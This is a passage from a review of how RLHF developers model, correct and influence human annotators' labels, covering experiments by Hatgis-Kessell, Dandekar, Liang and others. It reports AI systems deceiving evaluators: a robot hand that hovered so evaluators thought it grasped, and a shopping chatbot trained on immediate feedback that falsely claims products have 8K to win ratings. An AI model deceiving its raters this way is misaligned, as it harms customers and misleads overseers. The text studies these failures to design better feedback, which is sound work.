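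They checked this with data from an earlier experiment by Ho and colleagues, in which 60 people on Mechanical Turk moved around coloured grids. Each of three colours was either safe or carried a 2-point penalty, so the robot had to choose among eight possible reward functions. In one condition, people were asked only to score points. In the other, they were also paid for the points scored by a learner who would watch what they did.

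As the theorem predicts, the pedagogic robot did worse with literal people than the literal robot did with teachers. More surprisingly, the literal robot also did slightly better than the pedagogic robot with people who were trying to teach, although the difference was not significant. The pedagogic model described only 70.0% of these people better than the literal model did. In simulations with that mixture of people, the pedagogic robot's accuracy fell by about ten percentage points to 90%, while the literal robot's accuracy hardly changed. The mixture explains only part of the result, because the pedagogic robot still did better in those simulations. Real teachers must have departed from the model in other ways too.

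For RLHF, this result supports reading labels literally when developers can't tell which annotators are teaching. But the theorem assumes that teaching helps a literal learner. If an annotator votes down a joke she likes in order to protect children, she may mislead a literal learner about what adults want.

### When better predictions give worse inferences

Milli and Dragan also gave the pedagogic robot a model that mixed literal and pedagogic behaviour. This model predicted people's actions far better, but the robot's inferences did not improve. They prove that a better predictive model can even make inferences worse, which appears to undermine the case for descriptive accuracy.

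The proof uses nine observations, which we can picture as taxi rides. Of three passengers in a hurry, two took the motorway and one took the ring road. Of six relaxed passengers, two took the ring road and four took the coast road. Model 1 matches these proportions exactly. Model 2 matches them for passengers in a hurry, but wrongly predicts that relaxed passengers take the ring road two times out of three. The recorded routes are four times as probable under Model 1 as under Model 2.

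Suppose a learner sees only the routes, assumes that half of all passengers are in a hurry, and has to infer which ones are. With either model, the learner can identify passengers on the motorway and the coast road with certainty. For a passenger on the ring road, the probability of being relaxed is 50% under Model 1 and 67% under Model 2. Model 2 does better because two of the three ring-road passengers were relaxed. The joint probability of the right answers for all nine passengers is 0.148 under Model 2, compared with 0.125 under Model 1.

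Model 2 does better only because another assumption, that half of these passengers were relaxed, is wrong. Two-thirds were, and the error about routes happens to compensate. If the learner starts from the correct proportion, Model 1 gives a joint probability of 0.148 and Model 2 gives 0.128. The example shows that fixing one part of a learner can expose an error in another, but not that inaccurate decoders are better in general. Developers should therefore test a new preference model on people whose wants they know, and check the wants it infers as well as the labels it predicts.

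### A model chosen for convenience

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues argue that developers might choose another model over even a perfect descriptive model of all annotators, because it allows simpler algorithms, needs fewer labels, or comes with a mathematical guarantee. Partial return, for instance, takes much less computation to fit than regret.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues want to change how annotators produce labels, so that the chosen model describes them. If the change works, this convenient model will be accurate for the new labels. Decoding labels from before the change still requires the old model, because the convenient one is false for them.

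Their argument also implies that a label may be good because the learner will interpret it correctly, which has little to do with truth or wisdom. For example, if the learner assumes that labels reflect partial return, an annotator who thoughtfully considers what happens after each clip may confuse the learner more than one who considers only the clip.

### True beliefs and good results

The most modest standard is what the annotator would have said if she had known the relevant facts and still wanted the same things. It fits the robot-hand case well, because the evaluators wanted a grasp and thought they saw one, so correcting their mistake serves their own aim. Developers can often check the facts, and annotators are likely to welcome the correction.

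The weakness of an idealised model is that somebody has to decide which facts are relevant. An annotator rating a medical answer may need to know whether the dose is right. She may also need to know how frightened patients react to the wording, and learning this may change what she wants.

Dandekar and colleagues judge labels by how well the resulting agent performs under the true reward function. Annotators with accurate beliefs don't always give the best labels by that standard. In practice, developers would have to infer the true reward function from labels, and if they infer it wrongly, they will choose labels that efficiently train the wrong behaviour.

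### What a fully informed annotator would want

Some philosophers and economists define what is good for a person by what she would want if she knew more. John Harsanyi (1977), in *Morality and the Theory of Rational Behaviour*, distinguishes the preferences people show from their true preferences, which are those they would have if they knew all the relevant facts, reasoned with the greatest care and were in a suitable state of mind for choosing.

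Peter Railton (1986), in *Moral Realism*, asks what a fully informed version of a person would want her actual self to want. His example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and craves milk. He is dehydrated and milk would make him worse, so a fully informed Lonnie would want him to drink clear fluids. Railton's informed self is an adviser who takes the actual person's limits into account. An annotator's adviser would consider what the annotator can judge reliably as well as which clip is better.

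This standard requires more than true beliefs because information may change what a person wants. David Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, doubts that one person could have all the information at once. To compare two lives properly, the person might need to know what living each one is like. But some lives depend on not knowing about the alternatives, so nobody who knew everything could experience them as the people living them do. If she sampled lives one after another, the earlier ones could affect how she experienced the later ones.

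Connie Rosati (1995), in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*, adds that so much information might turn someone into a very different person. It is then unclear why the actual person should care what this other person wants for her.

These objections matter little when an annotator only needs to know how often a car crashes, but much more when she compares two ways for an assistant to console a widow. Someone who has lost a husband may judge differently from someone who hasn't, and it isn't obvious that more experience would lead them to agree.

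Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden (2016) raise a more basic objection in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*. They criticise economists who treat people as having consistent preferences hidden beneath psychological errors and try to recover those preferences by removing the errors. Suppose a customer takes cake when the cake is at the front of the counter, and fruit when the cake is at the back. She may not be making a mistake either time, because her desire for cake may depend on seeing it. If so, better reasoning wouldn't reveal which she really prefers.

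An annotator's view of an overtaking car may depend on the wording of the question even after she has learned the car's crash rate. If so, correcting her beliefs won't produce a single right label. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that people's views of what is rational are also unstable. In a study by Slovic and Tversky, participants disagreed about the rational answer to a puzzle about risk, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument.

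### Keeping the judgement she made

Doubts about informed preferences give developers a reason to keep the label an annotator actually gave, since she chose it and can be held to it. Armstrong and Mindermann's result adds a reason for caution, because anyone who separates her wants from her errors must use their own assumptions about what counts as an error. They argue that the resulting account also reflects the culture and personality of the person who gives it. A developer who corrects labels on annotators' behalf may be replacing the annotators' norms with his own.

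But respecting someone's judgement doesn't always mean keeping her label. The evaluators in the robot-hand case judged grasping to be good, and training on their approval of a hovering hand goes against that judgement. The case for keeping a label is stronger when the annotator saw what happened and a developer merely thinks she weighed it badly.

Tan Zhi-Xuan, Micah Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, question whether anybody's preferences should be the target. They argue that preferences don't capture everything that people mean by their values, and that people may reasonably be unable to rank some options. They propose aligning an AI system with standards that suit its social role, such as general-purpose assistant, and that the people affected could agree on. An annotator would then apply those standards rather than report her own tastes. But she could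 be wrong about the facts, so developers would still need to model her beliefs.

### A robot and a pan of soup

Suppose an annotator is comparing two clips of a robot that helps an old man at home. In the first, the robot carries a pan of hot soup to the table. In the second, it walks beside the man while he carries the pan himself. The annotator counts a scald as −100 and the effort the robot saves him as 1. She thinks the robot spills the soup on 1 trip in 20 and the man spills it on 1 in 50. The first clip therefore scores −4 and the second scores −2, so she prefers the second.

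She is wrong about the robot, which spills soup on only 1 trip in 200. With the right figure, carrying scores 0.5 and she would prefer the first clip. But the robot's neural network can't distinguish a pan of soup from a full kettle, and on half its trips the load is a kettle. It spills the kettle on 1 in 10 of those trips, so carrying the kettle scores −9. If it learns from the labels to carry soup, it will carry both and average −4.25, compared with −2 for walking beside the man.

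| Standard | Recommended label | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The judgement she made | Walk beside him | This is what she chose |
| True beliefs about the clip | Carry | The robot rarely spills soup |
| Best trained policy | Walk beside him | The robot would learn to carry kettles too |
| Fully informed preference | May have no single answer | Her view may depend on what she learns first |
| Standards for the robot's role | Neither, if the role requires asking | The man should decide who carries his soup |

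If the annotator first visits a burns ward, she may care more about scalds and want the robot to carry the pan. If she first spends a week with the man, she may learn that he is proud of carrying his own meals and want the robot to let him carry the pan himself. She might also reach the same view in either order, and then the informed standard would give an answer.

Two of these standards agree on the label, but for different reasons. If engineers teach the network to recognise kettles, the best trained policy will be to carry the soup, while the annotator's original judgement will not change. Better spill statistics would also help the developers apply the true-beliefs standard, but the developers could not use them to decide whether to give the man's pride more weight than the annotator did.

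Whichever model the developers choose, they should keep her original label and the spill rates she believed alongside any corrected label. If they store only the corrected label, "carry", the robot they train may scald the man, and when they later discover the problem with kettles, they will have no record that she preferred to let him carry his own soup.

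## Changing what annotators believe before they label

The developers in the soup example corrected the annotator's mistake after she had labelled the clips. They could instead have told her beforehand that the robot spills soup on only 1 trip in 200. She would then have based her label on the true figure, and nobody would have had to work out her beliefs afterwards.

Developers can also teach annotators a rule for labelling, or change the question they answer. These measures make labels fit the formula that the learning algorithm assumes, but may not make annotators' beliefs more accurate.

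### Displaying a score beside each clip

In the April 2026 version of their paper, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues report five randomised experiments on making labels fit a formula. Four used Knox and colleagues' delivery-van game or a variant of it, and in all of them the researchers taught participants what everything in the game was worth.

In the first experiment, 39 people saw each clip's partial return next to the clip, 43 saw its regret, shown as "opportunity cost", and 42 saw only the clips. Each person labelled 35 to 50 pairs by answering the question "Which shows better behavior?" The researchers didn't tell anyone to use the scores, but showing either score moved people's labels towards it (p < 0.01).

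Developers can't copy this in a real project, because calculating the score requires the reward function they are trying to learn. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues present it as a proof of concept.

### Teaching annotators a rule

The second experiment had ten people in each condition, and each person labelled 50 pairs. One group learned to calculate a clip's "score so far", which is its partial return. Another learned to calculate the "biggest possible final score", which is the score so far plus the most the van could still earn. When two clips start in the same place and the game involves no chance, the biggest possible final score ranks them in the same order as regret.

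Both groups practised on 18 pairs and received feedback on the last 12. They also learned what not to do. The partial-return group, for example, was told not to favour a path because the van might score more later. In the main task, the trained groups chose the path that scored higher on the measure they had learned, while the control group answered "Which path do you prefer?"

Training raised conformity to both models (p < 0.01). But the trained groups were also asked a different question, one that called for a calculation, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the training from the effect of the question.

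The p-values probably overstate the certainty, because the tests treat every label as independent although each group's labels came from only ten people. The researchers also replaced anyone who did badly on a quiz about the game or preferred hitting a sheep to not hitting one. This removed 9 of 19 people from the control group and 9 of 19 from the partial-return group, but only 1 of 11 from the regret group. If this difference wasn't chance, learning the regret rule may have helped people understand the game. In that case, the control group kept only people who understood it without that help, which may have made the effect of regret training look smaller than it was.

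A third experiment tested whether training in one game carried over to another. Participants learned a rule in the delivery game and then labelled clips from a spaceship game with different rewards. Training in partial return again raised conformity (p < 0.01), but training in regret had no detectable effect.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that learning the regret rule and then a second game tired people out. On a seven-point scale of how hard it was to focus, the regret group averaged 2.4 and the partial-return group 1.2. The regret group also felt less able to calculate the score, rating their ability 4.6 against 6.0. Regret training also had less room to change people's choices, since people in the control group already tended to choose the clip with lower regret. The researchers suggest teaching people to judge regret by intuition instead of calculation, but they haven't tested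 this.

### Changing only the question

The fourth experiment tested the most convenient intervention, rewording the question. Nine people per group labelled clips of the delivery van, and the control group again answered "Which path do you prefer?" Asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" moved labels towards partial return (p < 0.05). Asking "Which path reflects better decision-making?" had no significant effect on conformity to regret (p = 0.69).

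The fifth experiment added tunnels that send the van to a random tunnel elsewhere on the map. A good decision can then end badly, so regret and change in expected return no longer give the same ranking. Each group of ten people answered one of three questions: the control question, the question about decision-making, or "Which path do you prefer to start with?" The researchers intended the last question to favour change in expected return. Neither non-control question moved labels significantly towards the model it was meant to favour, but the question about which path to start with moved them significantly towards regret. The researchers would have missed this effect if they had checked only the intended model.

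The table below shows how often annotators chose the clip that the target model scores higher, a measure that does not assume the logistic rule. The last column compares the reward functions learned from each group's labels using the target model. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues judged these reward functions by how often the resulting policy was near-optimal, and they compared the results by looking at graphs, without a statistical test.

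| Intervention | Target model | Agreement, control → intervention | Learned rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displayed score | Partial return | 48.6% → 75.3% | Better |
| Displayed score | Regret | 55.9% → 75.8% | Better |
| Training | Partial return | 53.7% → 75.5% | Worse |
| Training | Regret | 68.8% → 75.4% | Better |
| Training, new game | Partial return | 60.0% → 86.3% | Better |
| Training, new game | Regret | 72.9% → 72.6% | Better |
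| New question | Partial return | 54.8% → 65.2% | Better |
| New question | Regret | 69.9% → 68.7% | Better |
| New question, tunnels | Change in expected return | 67.8% → 69.4% | Better |
| New question, tunnels | Regret | 65.9% → 61.2% | Mixed |

### When labels fit better but rewards do not improve

Training people in partial return made their labels fit the model much better, but the learned rewards were worse than the control group's. This result contradicts the statement in Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues' conclusion that all their training-based interventions improved the learned rewards.

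The researchers attribute this to the clips, which may not have fixed the constant that the partial-return model leaves undetermined. Most of the clips came from random moves, and only 72 of the 500 pairs included a clip that ended early. They then added 50 artificial labels for pairs in which one van reaches the goal early and the other is still driving. With these labels, the partial-return learner did better on every group's data. So even when annotators follow a model closely, their labels may not resolve its ambiguities.

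The partial-return learner also did well with labels from people trained in regret. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest that it may have learned to approximate the optimal advantage, which can work as a reward. If they are right, a developer using the standard algorithm might get better results by teaching annotators regret than by teaching them partial return, the rule the algorithm assumes.

Rewards also improved in two cases where regret labels fit no better than the control group's. With nine or ten people per group, this could be chance. Or the intervention might have corrected a few labels that strongly affected the learner, without changing average agreement much. Either way, developers can't substitute conformity for testing the trained agent.

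### Telling and showing annotators what the agent can do

Dandekar and colleagues want to change what annotators believe about the agent without changing how they judge it. The first of their two recommendations is to tell annotators about the agent's known limits, such as gaps in its training data or, for a car, an unusually wide turning circle. They warn that this depends on whether annotators can make sense of the information. Someone who learns that a car turns in 14 metres may not know which manoeuvres that rules out.

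The second approach is to alternate labelling with training, and to show annotators the current policy's behaviour before each round of labelling. This adds little work, because developers only have to run the agent and record it. Annotators also see how their earlier labels changed the agent's behaviour.

Dandekar and colleagues cite their driving study, in which a single video shifted labels, as evidence that this would work. But no group saw a fair sample of one car's driving, and nobody trained a car on the labels. The study is therefore stronger evidence that videos can influence annotators than that representative videos lead to better agents. Dandekar and colleagues leave a test with a full training process to future work.

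Even a fair sample can mislead if it is small. Suppose a car crashes on 1 trip in 50. An annotator who watches five random trips has a 90% chance of seeing no crash, and she would need to watch 149 for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. Developers could solve this by telling her how often crashes happen and showing her a few clips of what a crash looks like. For an AI agent that writes software, a record such as "finished 31 of its last 50 jobs" may be more useful than hours of recordings.

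### Today's agent and tomorrow's

The second recommendation doesn't quite match Dandekar and colleagues' standard. Their ideal belief is about the best agent that training on the labels can produce, but a video of the current policy shows the agent before that training. They acknowledge that it is hard to reason about what an agent will do after training, and they treat the current policy as informative about what the trained agent will be able to do.

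The current policy is a good guide to the agent's later abilities if each round of training changes the agent only slightly, or if the agent's limits are physical, but not if the agent is about to improve. In the running example, an annotator who has just watched the agent keep losing at $s_{\text{risk}}$ will label the safe clip as better, even if training on the same batch of labels is about to teach the agent to win. Without the video, she might have chosen correctly by assuming that the agent was competent.

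The first recommendation partly solves this problem, because Dandekar and colleagues suggest that developers might tell annotators about projected strengths and weaknesses, among other things. Suppose the agent's losing rate at $s_{\text{risk}}$ has fallen from 79% to 67% to 55% over three rounds, and the next batch again includes comparisons there. If the trend is linear, the rate will be 43% after the next round, which makes the risky action worthwhile. An annotator who sees only the latest figure would choose the safe action.

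The agent may stop improving, so developers can record a forecast before each round and compare it with the agent's measured performance afterwards. If the forecasts are repeatedly too optimistic, developers should give annotators the current figure or a more modest projection. In the first round, developers have no trend to use, so they should tell annotators that any forecast is a guess.

If the agent has learned to avoid $s_{\text{risk}}$, developers can start some demonstrations in that state, as long as they tell annotators that the agent doesn't normally go there.

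### Showing consequences before asking

Developers can also replace the annotator's guess about the future with an outcome. In *RLHS* (reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation), Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) propose simulating what happens after an interaction and asking for a judgement only once the evaluator has seen the result.

Their main example is a shopping chatbot. A customer needs a television with 8K resolution but can't see the specifications. The chatbot can, and it falsely tells her that a cheap model has 8K. She is delighted with the conversation until the television arrives, so her rating depends on whether she gives it before or after then.

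Let $z$ be her state of mind after the conversation, $s$ the facts about the televisions, and $U(s,z)$ the benefit she can expect if those are the facts. Her immediate rating reflects an average over her own beliefs $b$, while a rating with hindsight reflects an average over the simulator's estimate $w$:

$$V_{\text{now}}=\mathbb{E}_{s\sim b(\cdot\mid z)}\big[U(s,z)\big],\qquad V_{\text{later}}=\mathbb{E}_{s\sim w}\big[U(s,z)\big]$$

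The chatbot's words influence $z$, so in the first formula they can change both what she buys and what she thinks she has bought. In the second, they can change only what she buys, as long as the simulator doesn't base its facts on the conversation, so the chatbot gains nothing by raising false hopes.

Liang and colleagues also prove that, as the simulation gets longer, ratings approach those of an evaluator who sees the whole future. With a discount factor of 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, the difference between two options can be off by up to 1.09 after 20 simulated steps, but by less than 0.05 after 50. The proof assumes that the evaluator follows the logistic rule.

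To test the method, they created shops with three products, each with a price and eight features. Buying nothing has a utility of 0, and buying an unsuitable product has a utility of −1. For a suitable product, the utility is the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid. A customer who pays $1,250 when the cheapest suitable product costs $1,000 gets 0.8.

Llama-3.1-70B, a language model, served as the evaluator and simulated the outcomes, producing 10,000 training comparisons for each task. The table shows results for a smaller model, Llama-2-7B, trained with reinforcement learning to act as the shopping assistant. Ratings range from −1 to 1.

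| Feedback used in training | Average rating | Average true utility |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| After outcomes simulated by the large model | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| After outcomes simulated by the assistant's own model | 0.49 | 0.12 |

Training on immediate feedback produced an assistant that pleased its simulated customers but sold them the wrong things. Using even the weaker simulator removed most of this harm.

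Liang and colleagues then recruited 200 people to shop with help from a different trained model, Llama-3-8B. Half used a version trained on immediate feedback and half used a version trained with hindsight. Before learning what they had bought, the two groups were about equally satisfied, rating their satisfaction 3.74 and 3.69 out of 5. Afterwards, satisfaction fell to 2.65 in the immediate-feedback group and was 3.71 in the hindsight group. True utility averaged −0.16 with immediate feedback and 0.43 with hindsight. The regret rate, based on whether buyers chose to return the product, was 64% with immediate feedback and 23% with hindsight.

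These people tested the finished assistants, but a language model gave the feedback used to train the assistants. In a separate check, 30 people compared two shops in each of ten scenarios, and the majority agreed with the simulated evaluator every time. Ten scenarios are too few to establish close agreement, since an evaluator that matched the majority 75% of the time would match it in all ten about 6% of the time. A majority vote also hides disagreement between individuals.

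### What a simulation leaves out

The evaluator can still miss whatever the simulation doesn't show. In one case reported by Liang and colleagues, a customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks. The chatbot recommended a suitable one for $950 and didn't mention another for $770. The customer found out that her racks were adjustable, but not that she had overpaid. They call this partial hindsight, and they also trained models using full information about the options.

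Although the chatbot can't improve a simulated outcome through persuasion, training can still favour products that the simulator overrates. If the simulator assumes that every television lasts ten years, training won't discourage the chatbot from recommending brands that break after two. Developers would have to compare some simulated outcomes with real ones to detect such errors.

In longer tasks, developers must also decide how the agent behaves inside the simulation. Suppose they extend the clip from $s_0$ to $s_{\text{risk}}$ until the agent wins or loses. The annotator usually sees a loss if the simulation uses the current agent, and always sees a win if it uses a perfect one. The developers' choice of agent therefore sets $q$, which she would otherwise have to guess. The shopping task avoids this difficulty because the customer, not the chatbot, acts after the conversation.

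### Critiques written by AI

A critique can help when the annotator has trouble seeing what is wrong with an answer. The evaluators in Wen and colleagues' study, for instance, accepted faulty programs that passed the tests they thought of. A comment pointing to the faulty line might have changed their minds.

In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues at OpenAI trained language models to point out problems in code written by other models. When the code contained naturally occurring errors, people preferred the models' critiques to human ones in 63% of cases. The models also caught more bugs than paid human reviewers, but they sometimes reported bugs that weren't there. People working with a model caught about as many bugs as the model alone and reported fewer imaginary ones.

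A critic's false alarms matter because annotators may believe them. Suppose 20 of 100 programs are faulty, and a critic objects to 16 of those and to 20 of the 80 sound ones. An annotator who rejects every program the critic objects to will reject more sound programs than faulty ones. She can do better if each critique includes an input that supposedly makes the program fail, because she can run the program on that input and check.

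A critic trained on human approval is also rewarded for sounding convincing. If it is a copy of the model it criticises, it may miss the same mistakes. Developers can estimate how serious both problems are by planting bugs in some programs and leaving others correct, then comparing the labels of annotators who see critiques with those of annotators who don't.

### Calibration and manipulation

All these methods change labels, so a developer could use them to get the labels he wants. Dandekar and colleagues call it calibration if the behaviour shown to annotators is representative of what the agent really does, as unfiltered runs are, and manipulation if the developer hides failures to win approval. They recommend sampling from the current policy, because a misleading selection undermines the annotators' autonomy and the reliability of the labels.

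Asking whether the clips are representative works well for judging a developer who cuts every crash from a video, but less well for judging one who adds crashes because they are rare and important. If he shows three crashes and says they come from 150 trips, the clips are unrepresentative but the annotator isn't misled. Another developer might show five random trips, all safe, and leave her thinking the car never crashes. So it seems better to ask whether the annotator ends up with an accurate belief, and whether she knows how the developer chose the clips.

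Leading questions need a different test, because they may not contain any claim about the agent. "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" openly asks about part of what happened. It is fair if developers interpret the answer as a judgement of immediate outcomes, but misleading if they report it as what people prefer overall. "Which car avoids the reckless overtaking?" is worse, because it describes the manoeuvre as reckless before the annotator has judged it.

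Any wording of the question, even one meant to be neutral, will suit some models better than others. In the fourth experiment, the researchers chose the control question to reduce influence, but the resulting labels agreed with regret 69.9% of the time and with partial return 54.8% of the time. Developers should at least record the wording they used.

In the second experiment, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues asked the trained groups how often they agreed with the rule they had learned. On a scale from 1 to 7, the regret group averaged 6.3 and the partial-return group averaged 4.2. Many people in the partial-return group were therefore following a rule they thought was often wrong.

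The researchers stated the rule openly, so this isn't deception. A gymnastics judge may also apply a scoring code she dislikes, and nobody takes her scores to show which routine she enjoyed most. But developers who train annotators this way can't claim that the labels show how those people would have judged without the training. Developers also need a way to hear from annotators who think the rule gives the wrong answer in some cases.

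Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues don't intend to change what people want, but their experiments couldn't fully test whether training does so, because participants were told what to value in the games. An annotator who spends a day learning to rate medical advice by its immediate effects might start to care less about what happens to patients later. Developers could check for this by asking her the same questions before and after the training, using questions the training didn't cover, and asking some of them again a few weeks later.

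### Trying an intervention

A developer who wants to try one of these methods could proceed as follows.

1. Record the exact question, the instructions, any critique or simulated outcome, the version of the agent, and the way the demonstrations were selected. Before each annotator labels anything, ask her how often she expects the trained agent to succeed. Ask again after she has seen the information.
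2. Assign annotators at random to receive no information, the agent's current record, or that record with a projection. Vary the wording of the question separately, so that its effect doesn't get mixed up with the effect of the information. Give every group the same pairs, and repeat a few of them a week later.
3. Train a separate agent on each group's labels, with the same number of labels and the same algorithm. Include some tasks where the true reward is known, and count the people excluded from each group.
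4. Tell the annotators what the developers varied and why, and let them revise their labels. Keep both versions.

The information given to annotators has failed if it doesn't make their forecasts of the agent's behaviour more accurate. If their forecasts improve but the agent doesn't, the developers should check whether they taught annotators to predict an agent that was about to change. A training programme has failed if labels fit the formula better but the learned rewards get worse. In that case, the developers should first check whether the clips leave part of the reward undetermined. If ratings fall sharply once people see the real outcome, that suggests a simulation or critique missed something important. If many annotators withdraw their labels when they learn how the developers influenced them, the developers shouldn't train on those labels, however well they fit.
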